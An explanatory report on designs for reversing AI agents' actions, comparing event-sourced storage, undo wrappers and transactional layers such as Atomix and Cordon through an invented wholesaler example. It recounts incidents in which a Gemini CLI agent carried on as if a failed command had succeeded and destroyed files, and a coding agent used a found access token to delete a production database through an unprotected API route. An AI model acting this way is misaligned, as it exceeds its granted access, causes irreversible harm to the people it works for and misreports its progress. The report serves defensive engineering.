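# Event-sourced backends or retrofitted logs for undoing what AI agents do

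## What does undoing an agent's action require, and what are the two proposals?

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. It requests an operation, reads the result and decides what to request next. Each request is a tool call. Anthropic uses a similar definition in its research on agents and gives running code and calling external APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, as typical actions. Every tool has a backend, the system that holds whatever the tool reads or changes. The backend may be the company's own database or a folder of files. Often it is an application that an outside vendor runs and that the company can reach only through a software-as-a-service (SaaS) API. In that case, the company has no control over how the vendor stores the data.

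How fully an agent's mistakes can be reversed depends heavily on the backend, and most business software keeps only its current state. There are two main proposals for making reversal easier. One is to let agents act only through backends that store every change as a permanent event or that offer transactions. The other is to leave existing software as it is and add logs, saved prior values and inverse operations around it.

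An invented example helps compare the two proposals. A wholesaler has an agent clean up its customer records. At 10:00 the agent raises customer 117's credit limit from 5,000 to 50,000, deletes customer 204 as a supposed duplicate, and emails a price offer to a third customer. At 10:07 a colleague corrects customer 117's address. At 10:30 the wholesaler finds that all three of the agent's actions were wrong.

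### What an overwrite destroys

The wholesaler's database is a CRUD system, meaning that it creates, reads, updates and deletes records in place. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing*, a guide for software architects, describes the usual cycle: a program reads a record, modifies it, and writes the new values over the old ones. Unless a separate mechanism logs each operation, the history is lost. In SQL, the standard database language, the agent's change to customer 117 looks like this:

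`UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 50000 WHERE id = 117;`

That statement doesn't contain the old limit of 5,000, and running it overwrites that value in the record. At 10:30, someone could read the database and the full list of the agent's write requests, see that the agent set the limit to 50,000, and still not know what value to restore. If the agent happened to read the record first, the old value may survive in its transcript. The deletion leaves even less information behind, because a request to delete customer 204 only needs to contain the number 204.

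How easily a change can be undone depends partly on how the request expresses it. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) contrasts "add $10 to Martin's account" with "set Martin's account to $110". Subtracting $10 reverses the first. The second does not contain enough information to recover the earlier balance, so to reverse it, a system must save the previous value, called a before-image, while processing the change.

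Event sourcing avoids the loss by storing the changes themselves. Fowler illustrates this with a program that tracks ships. The ordinary version stores only each ship's current location. The event-sourced version also stores "King Roy departs San Francisco" and "King Roy arrives in Hong Kong" as separate entries, in order, and every change to the data has to begin as such an entry. The program can use this log to rebuild the current state from scratch or work out the state at any earlier moment. The two kinds of storage compare as follows for customer 117.

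| Time | CRUD record | Event log |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | Limit 5,000; old address | Limit set to 5,000; address entered |
| 10:00 | Limit 50,000; old address | Adds: agent set limit to 50,000 |
| 10:07 | Limit 50,000; new address | Adds: colleague corrected address |

The agent's event does not have to mention 5,000, because the earlier event that set the limit to 5,000 is still in the log.

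Many systems keep a log without being event-sourced. Fowler allows for designs in which the current state stays authoritative and the log exists for audit. In Microsoft's stricter usage, the log is the system of record, the authoritative source from which software derives everything else. This report uses "event-sourced backend" in that stricter sense. Databases also keep transaction logs for recovery and replication. *An Empirical Characterization of Event Sourced Systems and Their Schema Evolution* (2021), an interview study with 25 engineers, distinguishes these logs from event sourcing because they record technical changes, while an event corresponds to something that happened in the business. arc42's *Event Sourcing* draws a similar line for change data capture, which turns a CRUD database's row changes into a stream. The stream shows which values changed but not the intent behind the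 changes.

Rolling back an agent's own state can also be confused with undoing its actions. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes to event-source the agent itself, so that its objective, rules, tool calls and outputs all become entries in one log. That makes the agent's run auditable and replayable, but it does not undo the agent's changes to the wholesaler's database. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formally distinguishes the agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and accumulated information, from the world state its actions leave behind. Software can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the context short, but it can roll back the world state only in part, depending on the action. Deleting the last half hour from the agent's memory would leave customer 117's limit at 50,000 and remove the agent's record of why it was set.

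### Three conditions for exact restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tools into five reversibility classes. They define one class, "restorable", by the conditions that must hold before anyone can put things back exactly as they were.

The first condition is a full record of the prior state, either in a version history that whoever is restoring it can reach or in a copy made before the action ran. For customer 204, the record must cover whatever the database removed along with the customer's row, not just a name and an address. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case where there was no such record. A user asked the Gemini CLI coding agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded, and its move commands destroyed the files one after another. When the user asked it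 to revert the operation, it had no earlier copy to restore.

Second, the acting party must already have the power to write the old state back without another person stepping in. An incident at the cloud host Railway in April 2026 shows why this is a separate condition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental businesses use, and the first word from the host was that it could recover neither the database nor any backup. Railway did later restore the data. Abdelwahab, on Railway's own blog, explains that a deletion in the company's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once with no way to undo it. The agent had found an access token on disk and used the API. So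 the data still existed somewhere within Railway's reach, but neither the agent nor the customer could bring it back, and PocketOS had to depend on its vendor. (Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours.)

The third condition is that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The price offer fails this condition as soon as the customer opens the email. The credit limit might fail it too. Suppose customer 117 noticed the higher limit at 10:15 and placed an order for 30,000. The database field would be as easy to reset as before, but the wholesaler would now have an order it would never have accepted. We can't tell from the tool call alone whether the condition holds, because that depends on what other people did in the following half hour.

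An audit log is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi point out that it may satisfy the first condition and neither of the others. An entry reading "credit limit, 5,000 to 50,000, changed by agent, 10:00" preserves the prior value, but it includes neither permission to restore that value nor an operation that would do so, and it has no effect on a customer who has already read an email. Many audit logs don't meet even the first condition, because they list who touched which record and when, but not the earlier contents. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC lists the audit trail separately from an "undo file": a script that makes critical changes can create both, and the undo file contains the original state or the exact inverse operation.

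The three conditions do not cover the address correction that a colleague made at 10:07. She works for the wholesaler, so on a natural reading she is not an outside party, and all three conditions could hold for customer 117. Yet if someone restores the whole record as it stood at 9:59, the old credit limit comes back and her correction disappears. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat preserving legitimate later work as a separate requirement, and their recovery experiments test for it. For the wholesaler, a good undo has to produce a record that has never existed before, with the old credit limit and the new address.

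### Restoration and compensation

When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, the system can compensate by taking a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. A refund is the standard example. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed compensation for database transactions that ran so long they held up everyone else's work. Each long transaction is split into a sequence of shorter ones, and the system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions run to amend the part already done.

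*Revisable by Design* defines a reversible action strictly, as one where running the action and then its inverse is equivalent to doing nothing. Compensation is a weaker guarantee. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, the compensating step undoes a transaction's effects according to their meaning, "rather than by physically restoring a prior state". The result must be consistent, but it may differ from the state that would have existed had the mistaken transaction never run. The method leaves intact the work of other transactions that relied on the mistaken one, which is an advantage in a busy system. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes that others made at the same time, which is the colleague's situation at 10:07.

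This flexibility requires someone who knows the business. Microsoft's guide describes compensation logic as specific to each application and hard to generalise. Cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund, and the compensating step can itself fail. Waghmare and Sufi put compensable actions in a separate class and require that any difference left after compensation be bounded and that the party responsible accept it. A refund or delete button alone does not meet that standard. For the mistaken price offer, the wholesaler might send a second email withdrawing the first, or honour the price and take the loss, but the customer would still know about the offer.

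The term "compensating event" can mislead here. Writers on event sourcing use it for any correcting entry, since nobody may edit or remove the original. But an event that sets customer 117's limit back to 5,000 restores the limit exactly, and only the history is longer. Whether a correction counts as restoration or compensation depends on the resulting state and who has acted on it, not on whether the log still contains the mistake.

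### The two proposals

*Event stream and source everything* (Smits, 2026) makes the most uncompromising case for event-sourced backends. Smits, a software developer, had given AI coding tools write access to code for about two years, provided he approved everything that entered the main version, and he now wants to give agents access to production data. His rule is that an agent may only append events, not update or delete anything. If an agent files an invoice under marketing instead of legal, the wrong entry stays in the log, and a person or a second agent appends a correction that refers to it. He compares this to the version control system Git, where developers normally reverse a shared change by adding an opposite one.

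With event sourcing, nobody has to remember to save anything. Every change begins as an event, so the prior state is preserved even when the agent was careless or its designers didn't foresee the mistake. An agent that can only append events also cannot destroy the evidence of what it did. Events can include the reasons for a change, which helps whoever has to decide at 10:30 whether it was a mistake. Smits used to advise caution about event sourcing because of its drawbacks, but he now thinks its benefits outweigh them. His piece argues from experience and reports no recovery tests, and its claim that only this data model makes write access "genuinely safe" goes too far. An append-only log meets the first of the three conditions very well but cannot meet the third, and Smits himself wants peer review wherever an action touches money or leaves the system.

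*What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, by miclchen, proposes retrofitting the software that agents already use by putting a layer between the agent and every outside service. Reads and other harmless calls go straight through. Actions with some cost or leakage wait for review in a reversible form, such as a draft email or a tentative calendar entry. The agent needs a person's approval to delete data that has no version history or to write to someone outside the organisation. In one example, an hour of recruiting work leaves 17 actions in the queue, including eight draft replies and three interviews, while a request to delete a candidate's file waits for separate approval.

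Other versions let the action run and save what is needed to reverse it. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that saves enough state before any destructive action to roll it back. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a working coding agent that logs each file operation with the file's earlier contents and offers a single command to undo it. The security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" function based on snapshots, according to IT Brew.

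The strongest form of this argument is that storage design matters less than it seems. To restore customer 117's limit, the wholesaler needs one number, and a wrapper can read it just before the agent overwrites it, so nobody has to rebuild the database. The same wrapper can work with a vendor's application, which the wholesaler could not rebuild. It can also hold the price offer as a draft, which helps with the only one of the three actions that a perfect history can't help undo. The wrapper's weakness is coverage, which is event sourcing's strength. It protects against only the effects its designers foresaw, and only for calls that pass through it, whereas the agent at Railway went around the protected route.

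A design between the two changes neither the storage nor, in most cases, the tools. It is a transactional interface, which lets an agent prepare a group of changes that the system later commits or aborts together. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built one for agents out of adapters, small pieces of code that sit in front of each tool and declare what kind of effect it has. Reversible changes run immediately, and the adapter keeps a way to compensate for them. Emails and money transfers wait at the adapter until the commit. If the wholesaler had used such an interface, an abort before the commit would have discarded the price offer unsent, even with an ordinary CRUD database and no event log. In Atomix, however, a commit is final. If the agent's batch had committed at 10:01, the discovery at 10:30 would have come 29 minutes too late to abort it.

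## How does an event-sourced backend undo an agent's action?

An event-sourced backend corrects a mistake by adding a new event and leaving the old one unchanged. It computes the record from all the events, so the new event changes the record. In the example of the wholesaler's credit limit, the sequence starts with the agent's request at 10:00.

### From request to stored event

Young, one of the people who first proposed the pattern, distinguishes commands from events in the early guide *CQRS Documents*. A command is a caller's request, phrased as an order, such as "deactivate this inventory item". An event is the system's record of what happened, phrased in the past tense, such as "inventory item deactivated". A system can refuse a command but not an event, because the event has already happened. Fowler's earlier description doesn't make this distinction; in it, the event itself starts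 the change.

*An Empirical Characterization of Event Sourced Systems and Their Schema Evolution* defines the steps in between. For the agent's change to customer 117, they run as follows:

1. The agent sends a command: set customer 117's credit limit to 50,000.
2. The backend reads customer 117's event stream, which is the numbered sequence of events about that customer, and computes the current state from it.
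3. The backend checks the command against that state and the business rules. It either returns an error or produces an event, "credit limit set to 50,000".
4. The backend appends the event under the next free number in the stream. If someone else has taken that number in the meantime, the append fails and the backend has to read the stream again.
5. Other code reads the new event and updates the read copies, the tables and search indexes that supply screens and reports.

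The check in step 3 rejects only commands that break a rule. If the wholesaler has no rule against tenfold increases, the agent's command passes. The same would happen in a CRUD system with the same rules, so event sourcing doesn't make the mistake less likely.

Step 4 matters more when agents and people work on the same records, because it prevents them from silently overwriting each other's changes. If the agent and the colleague both read customer 117's stream when it contained two events, and both then tried to append event 3, one would succeed and the other would have to look at the new state before trying again.

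The read copies in step 5 can lag behind the log. An agent that checks its work by querying a read copy may still see 5,000 and send the command again. The engineers in the interview study described a similar problem among human developers, who often made decisions from query results before the latest events had reached the read copy. Four of the engineers avoided the lag by storing the event and updating the read copy in a single database transaction, which made their systems harder to scale.

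### Computing the record from its events

The calculation in step 2 is a fold, an operation that works through a list while carrying a running result. If s_0 is an empty record, e_n is the nth event and f is the rule for applying an event, then:

`s_n = f(s_(n-1), e_n)`

In this example, f is simple. An event about the limit replaces the limit, an event about the address replaces the address, and everything else carries over. With invented addresses, customer 117's stream looks like this once the wholesaler has corrected the mistake:

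| n | Time | Event e_n | Limit in s_n | Address in s_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier | Staff registered customer at 12 Mill Lane | None | 12 Mill Lane |
| 2 | Earlier | Staff set limit to 5,000 | 5,000 | 12 Mill Lane |
| 3 | 10:00 | Agent set limit to 50,000 | 50,000 | 12 Mill Lane |
| 4 | 10:07 | Colleague corrected address to 21 Mill Lane | 50,000 | 21 Mill Lane |
| 5 | 10:31 | Staff set limit to 5,000, cancelling event 3 | 5,000 | 21 Mill Lane |

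Young compares this to a bank ledger, where anyone can check the balance by adding up the deposits and payments. Replaying a long stream from the start every time would be slow, so many systems occasionally save a snapshot of the state and apply only the events after it.

The fold uses events rather than commands because replaying a command can repeat its side effects or fail. In Young's example, a customer adds two pairs of socks to an online order, and the shop reserves them through another system. Replaying the command "add 2 socks" could reserve them again, or fail if the shop's rules have changed since. Replaying the event only puts the socks back in the computed order.

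### Undoing the three mistakes

To find customer 117's old limit, someone at the wholesaler runs the fold only up to event 2, which gives 5,000. The correction then goes through the same five steps as any other command and becomes event 5. That event changes only the limit, so the fold now produces the record the wholesaler wanted, with the old limit and the new address, 21 Mill Lane.

Fowler also describes replaying the stream without the faulty event. Applying events 1, 2 and 4 gives the same limit of 5,000 and the new address. The two methods can give different results if someone else has since changed the same field. Suppose a manager had reviewed the account at 10:20 and set the limit to 8,000. Replaying without the agent's event would give 8,000, whereas a correction that set the limit to 5,000 would discard the manager's decision. A safer correction first checks whether the agent's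 event was the last one to set the limit. The log contains the information needed, but a developer has to write the check.

Later events may also depend on the mistake. For example, customer 117 might have placed an order for 30,000 at 10:15. Even replaying the log without the agent's event would keep that order, because the fold applies accepted events without repeating the checks that led to them. Someone has to decide whether to honour the order.

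When the later events are calculations, software can correct them. Young's book chapter *Whoops, I Did It Again* (Leanpub) gives an example from share trading. A trader buys 100 shares at $88.90 and another 100 at $88.95, then sells 100 at $88.98. If the trader's accounts match each sale to the most recent purchase, the profit is $3. Then the second purchase turns out to be invalid. The program goes back to the last point when the trader held no shares, recalculates from there without the invalid purchase, and appends the new results, a profit of $8 and no shares left. Downstream profit reports receive these as ordinary events. The recovery is thorough, but it works only because someone programmed it for that kind of trade.

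The wholesaler restores customer 204 in a similar way. The agent's deletion removed the customer from the read copies, but the log still holds the customer's registration and later events, with the deletion added as one more event. Young titles his discussion of this "There is no Delete". The wholesaler replays customer 204's events from before the deletion to rebuild the customer's state, then appends an event that reinstates the customer in that state. If the agent also moved 204's orders to the supposed original record, those moves may be in another customer's stream and will need separate corrections.

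Reinstating a customer requires an event type that the software can handle, and the wholesaler may never have needed one before. The Leanpub chapter describes a freight system with an event for a truck leaving the gate but none for the guard scanning the wrong truck. Developers can add the missing event in advance, write one when the mistake happens, or define a general "cancelled" event that points to the original. Every program that uses the log must then handle the new event correctly. Event sourcing keeps the old data automatically, but developers still have to build the operation that restores it.

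The price offer stays sent, and a replay could send it again. Fowler's remedy is to route all messages to outside systems through a gateway that doesn't forward them during replays. In his shipping example, a ship's arrival triggers a notice to customs, and the gateway sends the notice only when the program first processes the arrival. The gateway can also save answers from outside systems, so that replaying a 5 December event in late December uses the exchange rate from 5 December.

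Suppose the agent had good reason to raise the limit, but only to 6,000. The wholesaler could lower the limit by 44,000 in one step, or cancel the agent's change and then set the limit to 6,000. According to the Leanpub chapter, accountants generally prefer the two-step method for ledger errors because a later reader can see what the correct entry was meant to be. InfoQ (2014), reporting on one of Young's talks, describes the same practice for event-sourced systems.

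### What the undo depends on

The most important condition is that every writer uses the log. The colleague's address correction survived because her software recorded it as an event, just as the agent's did. If her application had written straight to the read copy, the new address would have vanished at the next rebuild, because the only address in the log would have been 12 Mill Lane. If only the agent uses the log and everyone else keeps editing the old database, the log will lack the changes that an undo should preserve.

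The log must also go back far enough. The wholesaler recovered the old limit because event 2 was in the stream. A company that moves existing data into an event-sourced system can start each stream with an event that contains the whole imported record. That is enough to undo later mistakes, but not to recover values overwritten before the move.

Events also have to be specific, for the undo as well as the audit. Microsoft's *Reference 3*, an introduction to the pattern, prefers "Seat E23 was booked by Alice" to a note that a name field in row E23 had changed. Suppose the wholesaler's software had only one event type, "customer updated", which contained the entire record. An employee who reversed the agent's change by appending the 9:59 version of the record would also bring back the old address, even though the log contained every change. To prevent this, the employee would have to compare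 successive versions to find what the agent changed, then build a new record by hand.

Undo also requires that nobody rewrite the log. Smits's proposal relies on agents having permission only to append, but event sourcing doesn't enforce that. Of the 19 systems in *An Empirical Characterization of Event Sourced Systems and Their Schema Evolution*, eight never changed a stored event. Another three changed events at set moments but kept permanent backups of the earlier versions. The remaining eight allowed changes and did not keep their backups forever. Engineers made most of these changes for technical reasons, often to fit old events to new software. None lost information about the system's current state, but an undo may need the state from before a mistake. An agent with the administrator's password to the event store could damage that history, just as the agent at Railway damaged a database.

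If the agent had changed 900 customers, the wholesaler would also have to find all 900 streams that need correcting. The Leanpub chapter recommends building a temporary read copy to list the affected records and simulate the corrections. The chapter also recommends running the corrections only after people have discussed the consequences. Finding the streams is easy if each event includes the agent's name and run ID. The interview study defines a command as affecting only one stream, so 900 corrections require 900 commands, and some could fail while others succeed.

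### Logs of the agent's own work

Some recent projects event-source the agent's own history instead, and leave the databases and applications it changes as they were.

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used toolkit for building coding agents. The toolkit appends each message, tool call and tool result to a log and saves each entry as a small file. After a crash or a pause, it reads the files, rebuilds the conversation and continues from the last event. The paper measures the delay this adds by replaying 39,870 events from 433 conversations on a coding benchmark. Saving an event took 0.20 milliseconds at the median, and recovering a conversation took 7.4 milliseconds, or 32.1 for the longest one. The delay hardly matters, because calls to a language model typically take between 1 and 30 seconds.

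These figures show that storing an agent's history takes few resources, but they don't measure undoing anything the agent did to an outside system. The recovery procedure includes a search for tool calls with no recorded result. If a crash happened just after the wholesaler's agent sent its command to set the limit to 50,000, the log would contain the command but no result, and only the wholesaler's database could show whether the limit had changed.

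*The Log is the Agent* extends the idea with ActiveGraph, a system that saves every model and tool response and reuses them during a replay instead of making the calls again. A user can go back to step 150 of a 200-step run, change a setting and continue from there without paying for the earlier calls again. In the paper's main example, an agent researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run gave an identical log. All model and tool responses came from prepared recordings, so the example could not affect anything outside the program.

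If the wholesaler's agent ran on ActiveGraph and someone restarted its run from 9:59, the agent would use the saved answer that customer 117's limit was 5,000, while the database still held 50,000. According to the paper, a replay reproduces only the record of an outside change.

Such a log would still be useful at 10:30. ActiveGraph links each result to the event that caused it and the model request behind it, so the wholesaler could trace why the agent took customer 204 for a duplicate and might find out whether other deletions rest on the same error. Adding the run's identifier to the backend's events would link the two logs, so the wholesaler could trace the mistake in the agent's log and find the data to correct it in the backend's.

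### Agents that can only propose changes

*ESAA* (Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents; dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes a design closer to an event-sourced backend. Its agents write software but have no permission to change files or the log, so they can only submit a structured proposal, such as a patch to a source file, or report a problem. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks each proposal's format and whether the agent may take that action in that part of the project. If the proposal passes, the orchestrator writes the files, appends events to the log and updates a task list computed from the log. Otherwise it rejects the proposal. It can later recompute the task list from the beginning and compare digital fingerprints to check that the stored copy still matches.

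This follows Young's distinction between commands and events: the agent makes requests, which the system may refuse. In the paper's abstract, the orchestrator saves events before it writes files, but the description of the implementation lists the file write first. If the orchestrator writes the file first and crashes before saving the event, it could leave a changed file with no record of the change.

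Dos Santos Filho reports two case studies. In the smaller one, three AI coding tools built a landing page in nine tasks and produced 49 events. In the larger one, four agents worked on a clinical dashboard with 50 tasks and produced 86 events over about 15 hours. Dos Santos Filho writes in the abstract that both projects finished successfully, but in the body of the paper lists the dashboard as having 31 of 50 tasks and eight of 15 phases complete. Both projects had passed the fingerprint check up to that point.

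The fingerprint used in that check includes the project details and the task list but not the contents of the files, so it would still match if a source file had changed without the orchestrator's knowledge. The dashboard's log also left out file writes to save space. It used about 15 kilobytes for 86 events, or roughly 175 bytes each, which is enough to record that an agent claimed or completed a task but not to rebuild the code. Because that project event-sourced its task list but not its software, anyone who wanted an earlier version of a file would have needed Git or a backup.

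Neither case study included an attempt to undo anything. The orchestrator rejected no proposals in either project, so there is no evidence of how well it would stop a harmful one. The dashboard project included work on a database, but the paper reports no test in which agents changed live business records or edited data that a person was also editing. Dos Santos Filho says the two cases show technical feasibility, and leaves the handling of conflicting file changes to future work. The design doesn't aim to reverse finished work. Once a task is done, nobody can reopen it, and a defect leads to a new repair task.

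## Do transactional interfaces give the same protection without event sourcing?

An event-sourced backend keeps the events someone needs to correct a change after it takes effect. A transactional interface instead lets a person or program check staged changes before the backend commits them. Such a backend doesn't have to keep events, because aborted changes never become part of its lasting state.

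If the wholesaler's transaction had not yet committed at 10:30, aborting it then would have discarded the price offer email before it was sent. No event log could have done that, but staging doesn't help with errors found after the commit.

Most SQL databases let a program group changes and roll them back, but only within a single database. The wholesaler's agent used a database and an email service in the same task, and rolling back one does not affect the other. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, extends transactions to any tool whose calls can go through an adapter.

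### How Atomix separates running a tool from settling its effect

Agent software usually treats a change as final once the tool returns a result. In Atomix, a tool can run early in the task while the decision about its effect waits. A transaction passes through four stages:

1. While it is open, the adapters record every resource the agent reads or changes.
2. The orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, seals it once every outstanding call has finished. Any later read or change aborts the transaction.
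3. Atomix checks whether earlier work on the same resources has finished.
4. Atomix commits the transaction or aborts it.

Sealing has to come before the check, because Atomix can't check every resource until the list of resources stops growing.

For the check, Atomix numbers the agents' work in order. Each resource r has a frontier, and the orchestrator may raise it to a number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touched r has committed or aborted. Let R(T) be the resources that transaction T read or changed, and e(T) the highest number among those reads and changes. T may commit only if:

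`frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)`

Suppose transaction 7 raises customer 117's limit, while another agent, in transaction 8, has read the old limit of 5,000 to decide the customer's payment terms. Transaction 8 has to wait for 7. If 7 commits, the limit 8 read is out of date, so Atomix aborts 8 and retries it with the new limit. Agents working on other customers don't wait.

Atomix holds irreversible effects, such as emails, and "bufferable" ones, such as writes to local files, in a private area until the commit. Most database writes count as reversible and go through immediately, and an abort runs their compensating steps in reverse order. Everyone at the wholesaler would therefore see the limit of 50,000 from 10:00, and customer 117 could place an order against it before an abort restored the old limit. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this early visibility as a consequence of working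 with services that they can't modify.

The colleague's address correction at 10:07 is also less safe than the frontier rule might suggest. Atomix tracks only changes that pass through its adapters, and she would have made hers on her normal screen. An abort at 10:30 would erase her correction if the compensating step restored the whole record to its earlier state.

Whoever connects Atomix to an agent also decides which actions belong in one transaction. The paper recommends the smallest group of actions that has to succeed or fail together. If the wholesaler had put each of the agent's three actions in its own transaction, aborting the email would have left the deletion in place.

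### What the Atomix experiments measured

The main recovery test used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for a simulated shop. Mohammadi and colleagues ran the model GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks and injected a fault into each tool call with 10% or 30% probability. Some calls never ran, some timed out, some ran twice, and some took effect but returned an error. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent solved the task without duplicate or leftover changes.

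A separate test used a real server to receive emails and web requests. Each method went through 500 trials with a reason to stop the message, such as a failed tool or an out-of-date read, and 500 more in which the message should go out.

The researchers built simplified versions of the comparison methods into the same test program. Checkpoint and replay restores the agent's saved progress and runs the agent again from that point. With try-confirm-cancel, each tool first reserves a change and later confirms or cancels it. The compensation-only method follows the saga design.

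| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Invalid messages sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try, confirm, cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Compensation only | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix didn't reach zero invalid messages by blocking everything. The compensation-only method did badly because nothing can recall a delivered email. Replay sent invalid messages after tool failures and timeouts because rerunning the task repeated calls that had already gone out.

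On recovery alone, Atomix has no clear advantage over replay. At 30% faults, Atomix succeeded 17 times and replay 16. At 10% faults, with 114 runs each, Atomix succeeded in 59% and replay in 54%. Both differences are within chance. The samples are small throughout. With no faults, Atomix succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, a lower rate than with 10% faults. When faults arrived in bursts, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and the agent with no transactions in 60%.

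Atomix's advantage depended heavily on the type of fault. When every fault was a call that took effect but returned an error, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs and the agent without transactions in 30%. After such an error, an agent can't tell whether to retry, since a second attempt might apply the change twice. When the only fault was duplicate delivery, the agent without transactions did at least as well, succeeding in 73% of runs compared with 67% for Atomix.

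The isolation experiments are closer to the problem of later writers. Several agents worked on the same retail order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. With four agents and no transactions, about five conflicting pairs of changes went through per run. Locking the order during each call barely helped, because an agent released the lock between reading the order and acting on what it had read. Atomix let no conflicts through in 100 runs. Locking the order for the agent's whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 even when they were working on different orders. With eight agents and a real language model choosing the actions, there were seven conflicts per run without transactions and none with Atomix.

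An older technique also let no conflicts through. It checks for out-of-date reads just before writing and rejects the write if it finds one. In a final test that combined faults, competing agents and confirmation messages, 82% of its runs were clean, compared with 84% for Atomix, 81% for workflow-wide locking and 79% for try, confirm, cancel. Atomix's advantage over these older methods is therefore mostly convenience. It handles every class of effect with about 17 lines of declarations per tool, while try, confirm, cancel needed about 50.

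All these faults were technical, whereas the wholesaler's three tool calls worked as the agent requested. Mohammadi and colleagues briefly tested this case by giving Atomix 22 transactions that ran properly but had the wrong content. Atomix committed all 22, but committed none after they added a rule that checked the content before commit. The wholesaler could write a rule against tenfold increases in credit. A rule that recognises a mistaken duplicate is much harder to write, because the agent presumably treated the check as already done.

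Atomix also relies on correct labels. When adapters gave an effect the wrong class, 17 of 200 irreversible actions escaped its control. When adapters named too few resources, it failed to prevent conflicts in 66 of 200 trials. Even with perfect labels, Atomix releases a transaction's emails one after another, so a failure halfway through leaves only some of them sent. The prototype runs in a single process and is not claimed to provide protection across several machines.

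### Checking a whole task before commit

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also hides local changes until commit. Its prototype applies file writes, deletions and supported configuration changes to shadow state, a private view that only the agent can read. It holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. If the task fails its checks, Cordon discards the shadow state and cancels whatever is still in the outbox.

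Cordon also records how each result led to the next. In one example, an agent reads server logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each step looks reasonable alone, and the message may not contain the exact key, but the record shows that it derives from a secret. Cordon can then block the message or ask a person to approve it.

The researchers built 45 workflows, each with a risky effect. An agent without protection committed the effect in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 before commit, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows covered five families of risk that Cordon's rules address directly, including sensitive writes, leaked secrets and mass deletions, so the result shows that the checks work on the kinds of harm they were written for. The wholesaler's mistakes are different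 because raising one limit, deleting one customer and emailing one offer could all be within the agent's authority. A rule against mass deletion would not stop the agent from deleting customer 204.

In a smaller test of rollback, Cordon reversed the bad step in five prepared cases, with a median time of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue afterwards in all 15 checks. Rollback covers local state that Cordon controls. A change to a vendor's customer database would have to wait in the outbox like an email, and once Cordon releases an outside effect, it can only keep a record for audit or compensation.

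Neither set of experiments measured how often people or programs notice a business error before commit. How much a transactional interface would have helped the wholesaler depends on that rate. A reviewer at 10:05 who knew customer 204 might have caught the error and saved the record, while one who approves forty batches an hour might have missed it.

### What outside systems would have to offer

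Atomix and Cordon both work around services that were built to act immediately. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) argues that the services themselves have to change. Most were built for people, whose requests are infrequent, deliberate and mostly correct. Agents try alternatives, send many requests in parallel and often abandon what they started. An orchestrator can't do much about a payment or a new virtual machine if the service offers no way to hold back or cancel the request.

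The paper proposes five primitives, or basic operations, for such services:

1. The service accepts an identifier for the agent's transaction, passes it on to any other service it calls, and can revert everything done under that identifier.
2. A write stays tentative until the caller confirms it, as in try, confirm, cancel, or else the service provides a way to compensate for it.
3. A caller can make a write conditional on the data it read earlier. The service refuses the write if that data has changed.
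4. Each operation declares whether it only reads, whether repeating it is harmless, and whether the caller can reverse it, and names its inverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to agents, already has labels that go some way towards this.
5. The service can cheaply create versions or branches of its state, so that parallel agents can each work on a private copy and merge the results, with any conflicts made visible.

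Mraz and colleagues consider the last of these the most important. For the wholesaler's colleague, the conditional write would matter just as much. An undo could set the limit to 5,000 only if it is still 50,000, so that it wouldn't overwrite a limit a manager had set in between. An ordinary CRUD database can support this condition without storing events.

Reverting everything under an identifier is more demanding. If the service only has to revert changes before confirmation, it can discard the old values when the caller confirms. To revert them an hour or a month later, it has to keep those values the whole time, and so store much of the history that an event log would contain. The paper doesn't set a time limit for this primitive.

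It does raise the question of how long a service should hold tentative writes. An agent's task may run for minutes or hours, and a service can't keep unfinished changes forever. It could cancel them automatically after a deadline, but the researchers leave open how to do that without aborting legitimate slow work. Suppose the wholesaler ran its clean-up overnight and a manager reviewed it at nine. A one-hour deadline would discard every correct change along with the mistakes. A twelve-hour deadline would keep the changes, but any salesperson who opened a record before the review would have to know whether to use the confirmed limit or the tentative one.

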